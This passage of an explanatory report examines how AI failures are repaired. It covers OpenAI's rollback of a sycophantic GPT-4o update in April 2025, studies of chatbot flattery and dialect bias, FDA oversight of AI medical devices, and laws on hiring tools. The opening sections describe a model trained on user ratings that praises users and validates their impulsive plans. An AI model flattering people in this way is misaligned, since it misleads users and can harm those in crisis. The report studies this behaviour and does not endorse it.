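On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. Unlike a subgroup failure, it affected all users, and anyone could see it without a blood test or a table of error rates.

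OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The company trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as accuracy and safety. It had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

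Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. Average satisfaction hid the problem much as average accuracy had hidden the oximeter's error, although the problem emerged within days rather than years.

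By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the repair reached a very large number of them almost at once.

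OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if other measurements looked good. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation describes a reward signal meant to reduce sycophancy.

The company removed an extreme version of flattery, but milder flattery remains common. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that experts saw no easy fix. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions, such as how to invest or share money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's view. The researchers also sent the opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On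 average, these were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the experiment, and newer models were not clearly better or worse than older ones.

This everyday flattery may do less harm than people expect. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further towards their first inclination. On average it moved them away from it, apparently because it also gave them useful information. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, this benefit shrank, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. The average result is reassuring for ordinary decisions, but the experiment did not study people in a mental health crisis, who were among OpenAI's concerns.

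### Why a central update is not always a cure

OpenAI could repair ChatGPT quickly because it could go back to an acceptable earlier version. No such version exists for dialect prejudice, which Hofmann and colleagues found in every family of models they tested and Törnberg found again two years later. Developers would have to train a better model, and the new one could still turn out worse. Abdullah and Orji cite a study by Fleisig's team in which GPT-4 understood less prestigious varieties of English better than GPT-3.5 did, but stereotyping in its answers was 18 percentage points higher. Hospitals, by contrast, can expect an oximeter's error to stay much the same until they replace the device.

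A repair may also work only on the test that revealed the problem. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets written in two dialects for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects was larger when a model saw both versions of a tweet together than when it rated them separately. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions the same scores. This reduced the gap for several traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it compared the two versions directly. A developer who tested only single tweets could easily think the problem was solved, yet the bias could remain when an employer used the model to compare applicants.

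Telling a model to ignore the patient's background is cheaper than retraining it, but the results are uneven. In Wong's experiment, the instruction removed the gap between Claude's highest and lowest rates but only halved Gemini's difference between rich and poor postal codes. For one pair of areas, it made the difference larger. Singh and colleagues found that telling the model to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the accuracy gap. Having the model rewrite the story as a doctor's case note and answer from the note halved the gap, but the notes sometimes contained invented details.

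Updates do not reach every copy of a model either. Companies such as Meta publish models for anyone to download, and Young and Matthews report that hospitals increasingly run them on their own computers for privacy and to save money. If Meta corrects a fault in its next model, the old one stays on those computers until somebody replaces it, much like an oximeter in a hospital drawer. Nobody can recall the copies, and the developer may not know who has them. But unlike an online service, a downloaded model doesn't change without warning, so a hospital can test it once and know that later patients will get the same model.

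There is little direct evidence of how often or how quickly developers repair the failures that evaluators report. OpenAI published the dates of its GPT-4o repair, but for the other failures the evidence comes from later tests by outsiders. The hiring bias found in GPT-3.5-turbo was absent from the OpenAI model that Gao and colleagues tested from July 2024, 14 months later. Dialect prejudice remained two years after Hofmann and colleagues reported it. Neither comparison can show whether a report caused a repair, because developers change many things between models and the tests were different. Researchers also tend to re-test the failures that attract attention, so these cases may give too favourable a picture.

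### What the public record shows about AI medical devices

Hospitals also use AI products that the FDA reviews before sale, mostly to analyse medical images. By July 2023 the agency had cleared 691 of them, 97% by comparison with an earlier device, the route oximeters also take. The public summaries for 660 of the 691 gave no demographic information about the people tested, so buyers usually could not find out whether a product had been tried on patients like theirs.

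Summaries for only 60 devices broke down performance by group, most often by sex or age. Seventeen covered race or ethnicity, and one covered skin tone. As with oximeters, the summaries may leave out information that manufacturers gave the FDA. They also cover few, if any, products based on the language models described above, because most of the devices were for radiology and many were several years old.

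Reports filed after a product goes on sale are unlikely to fill the gap. The FDA had received 489 reports of problems, about just 36 of the devices, and 458 of these were malfunctions. A doctor can report that a program has crashed or turned a scan upside down, but cannot see a pattern by race in one missed tumour or one wrong oximeter reading. Manufacturers do repair AI products when somebody can identify the fault. They had recalled 40 devices a total of 113 times, mainly because of software faults.

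The FDA published draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025. Taylor reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, ahead of the oximeter guidance. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images. None of these three documents would bind manufacturers.

### Laws on hiring tools

New York City has gone beyond guidance with Local Law 144, which has been in effect since July 2023 and requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. A team led from Cornell University checked 391 employers and reported in 2024 that only 18 had published an audit, so applicants and researchers could see very few results. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that plays a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does.

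An audit can also meet the requirement and miss an important failure. Most of the models released since 2024 that Gao and colleagues tested would look nearly fair in an audit that compares only how often candidates of each race and sex advance. Such an audit could miss a penalty for writing in African American English, particularly if the tool slightly favours Black names. It would also miss the lower hiring odds for disabled candidates. A law that named these failures would be out of date once evaluators found others, so regulators would have to keep updating the tests.

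The European Union's AI Act is broader. Gao and colleagues note that it treats recruitment software as high-risk, so companies must show that a system meets the Act's requirements and then keep monitoring it. These duties were due to apply to recruitment software in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027. The new date is August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether the duties lead companies to repair failures.

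People who think hiring software discriminated against them can already sue under older laws. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software is used by most of the largest American companies, must face a class action. The claimants must still prove their allegation that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that much may depend on which version of the software handled each application.
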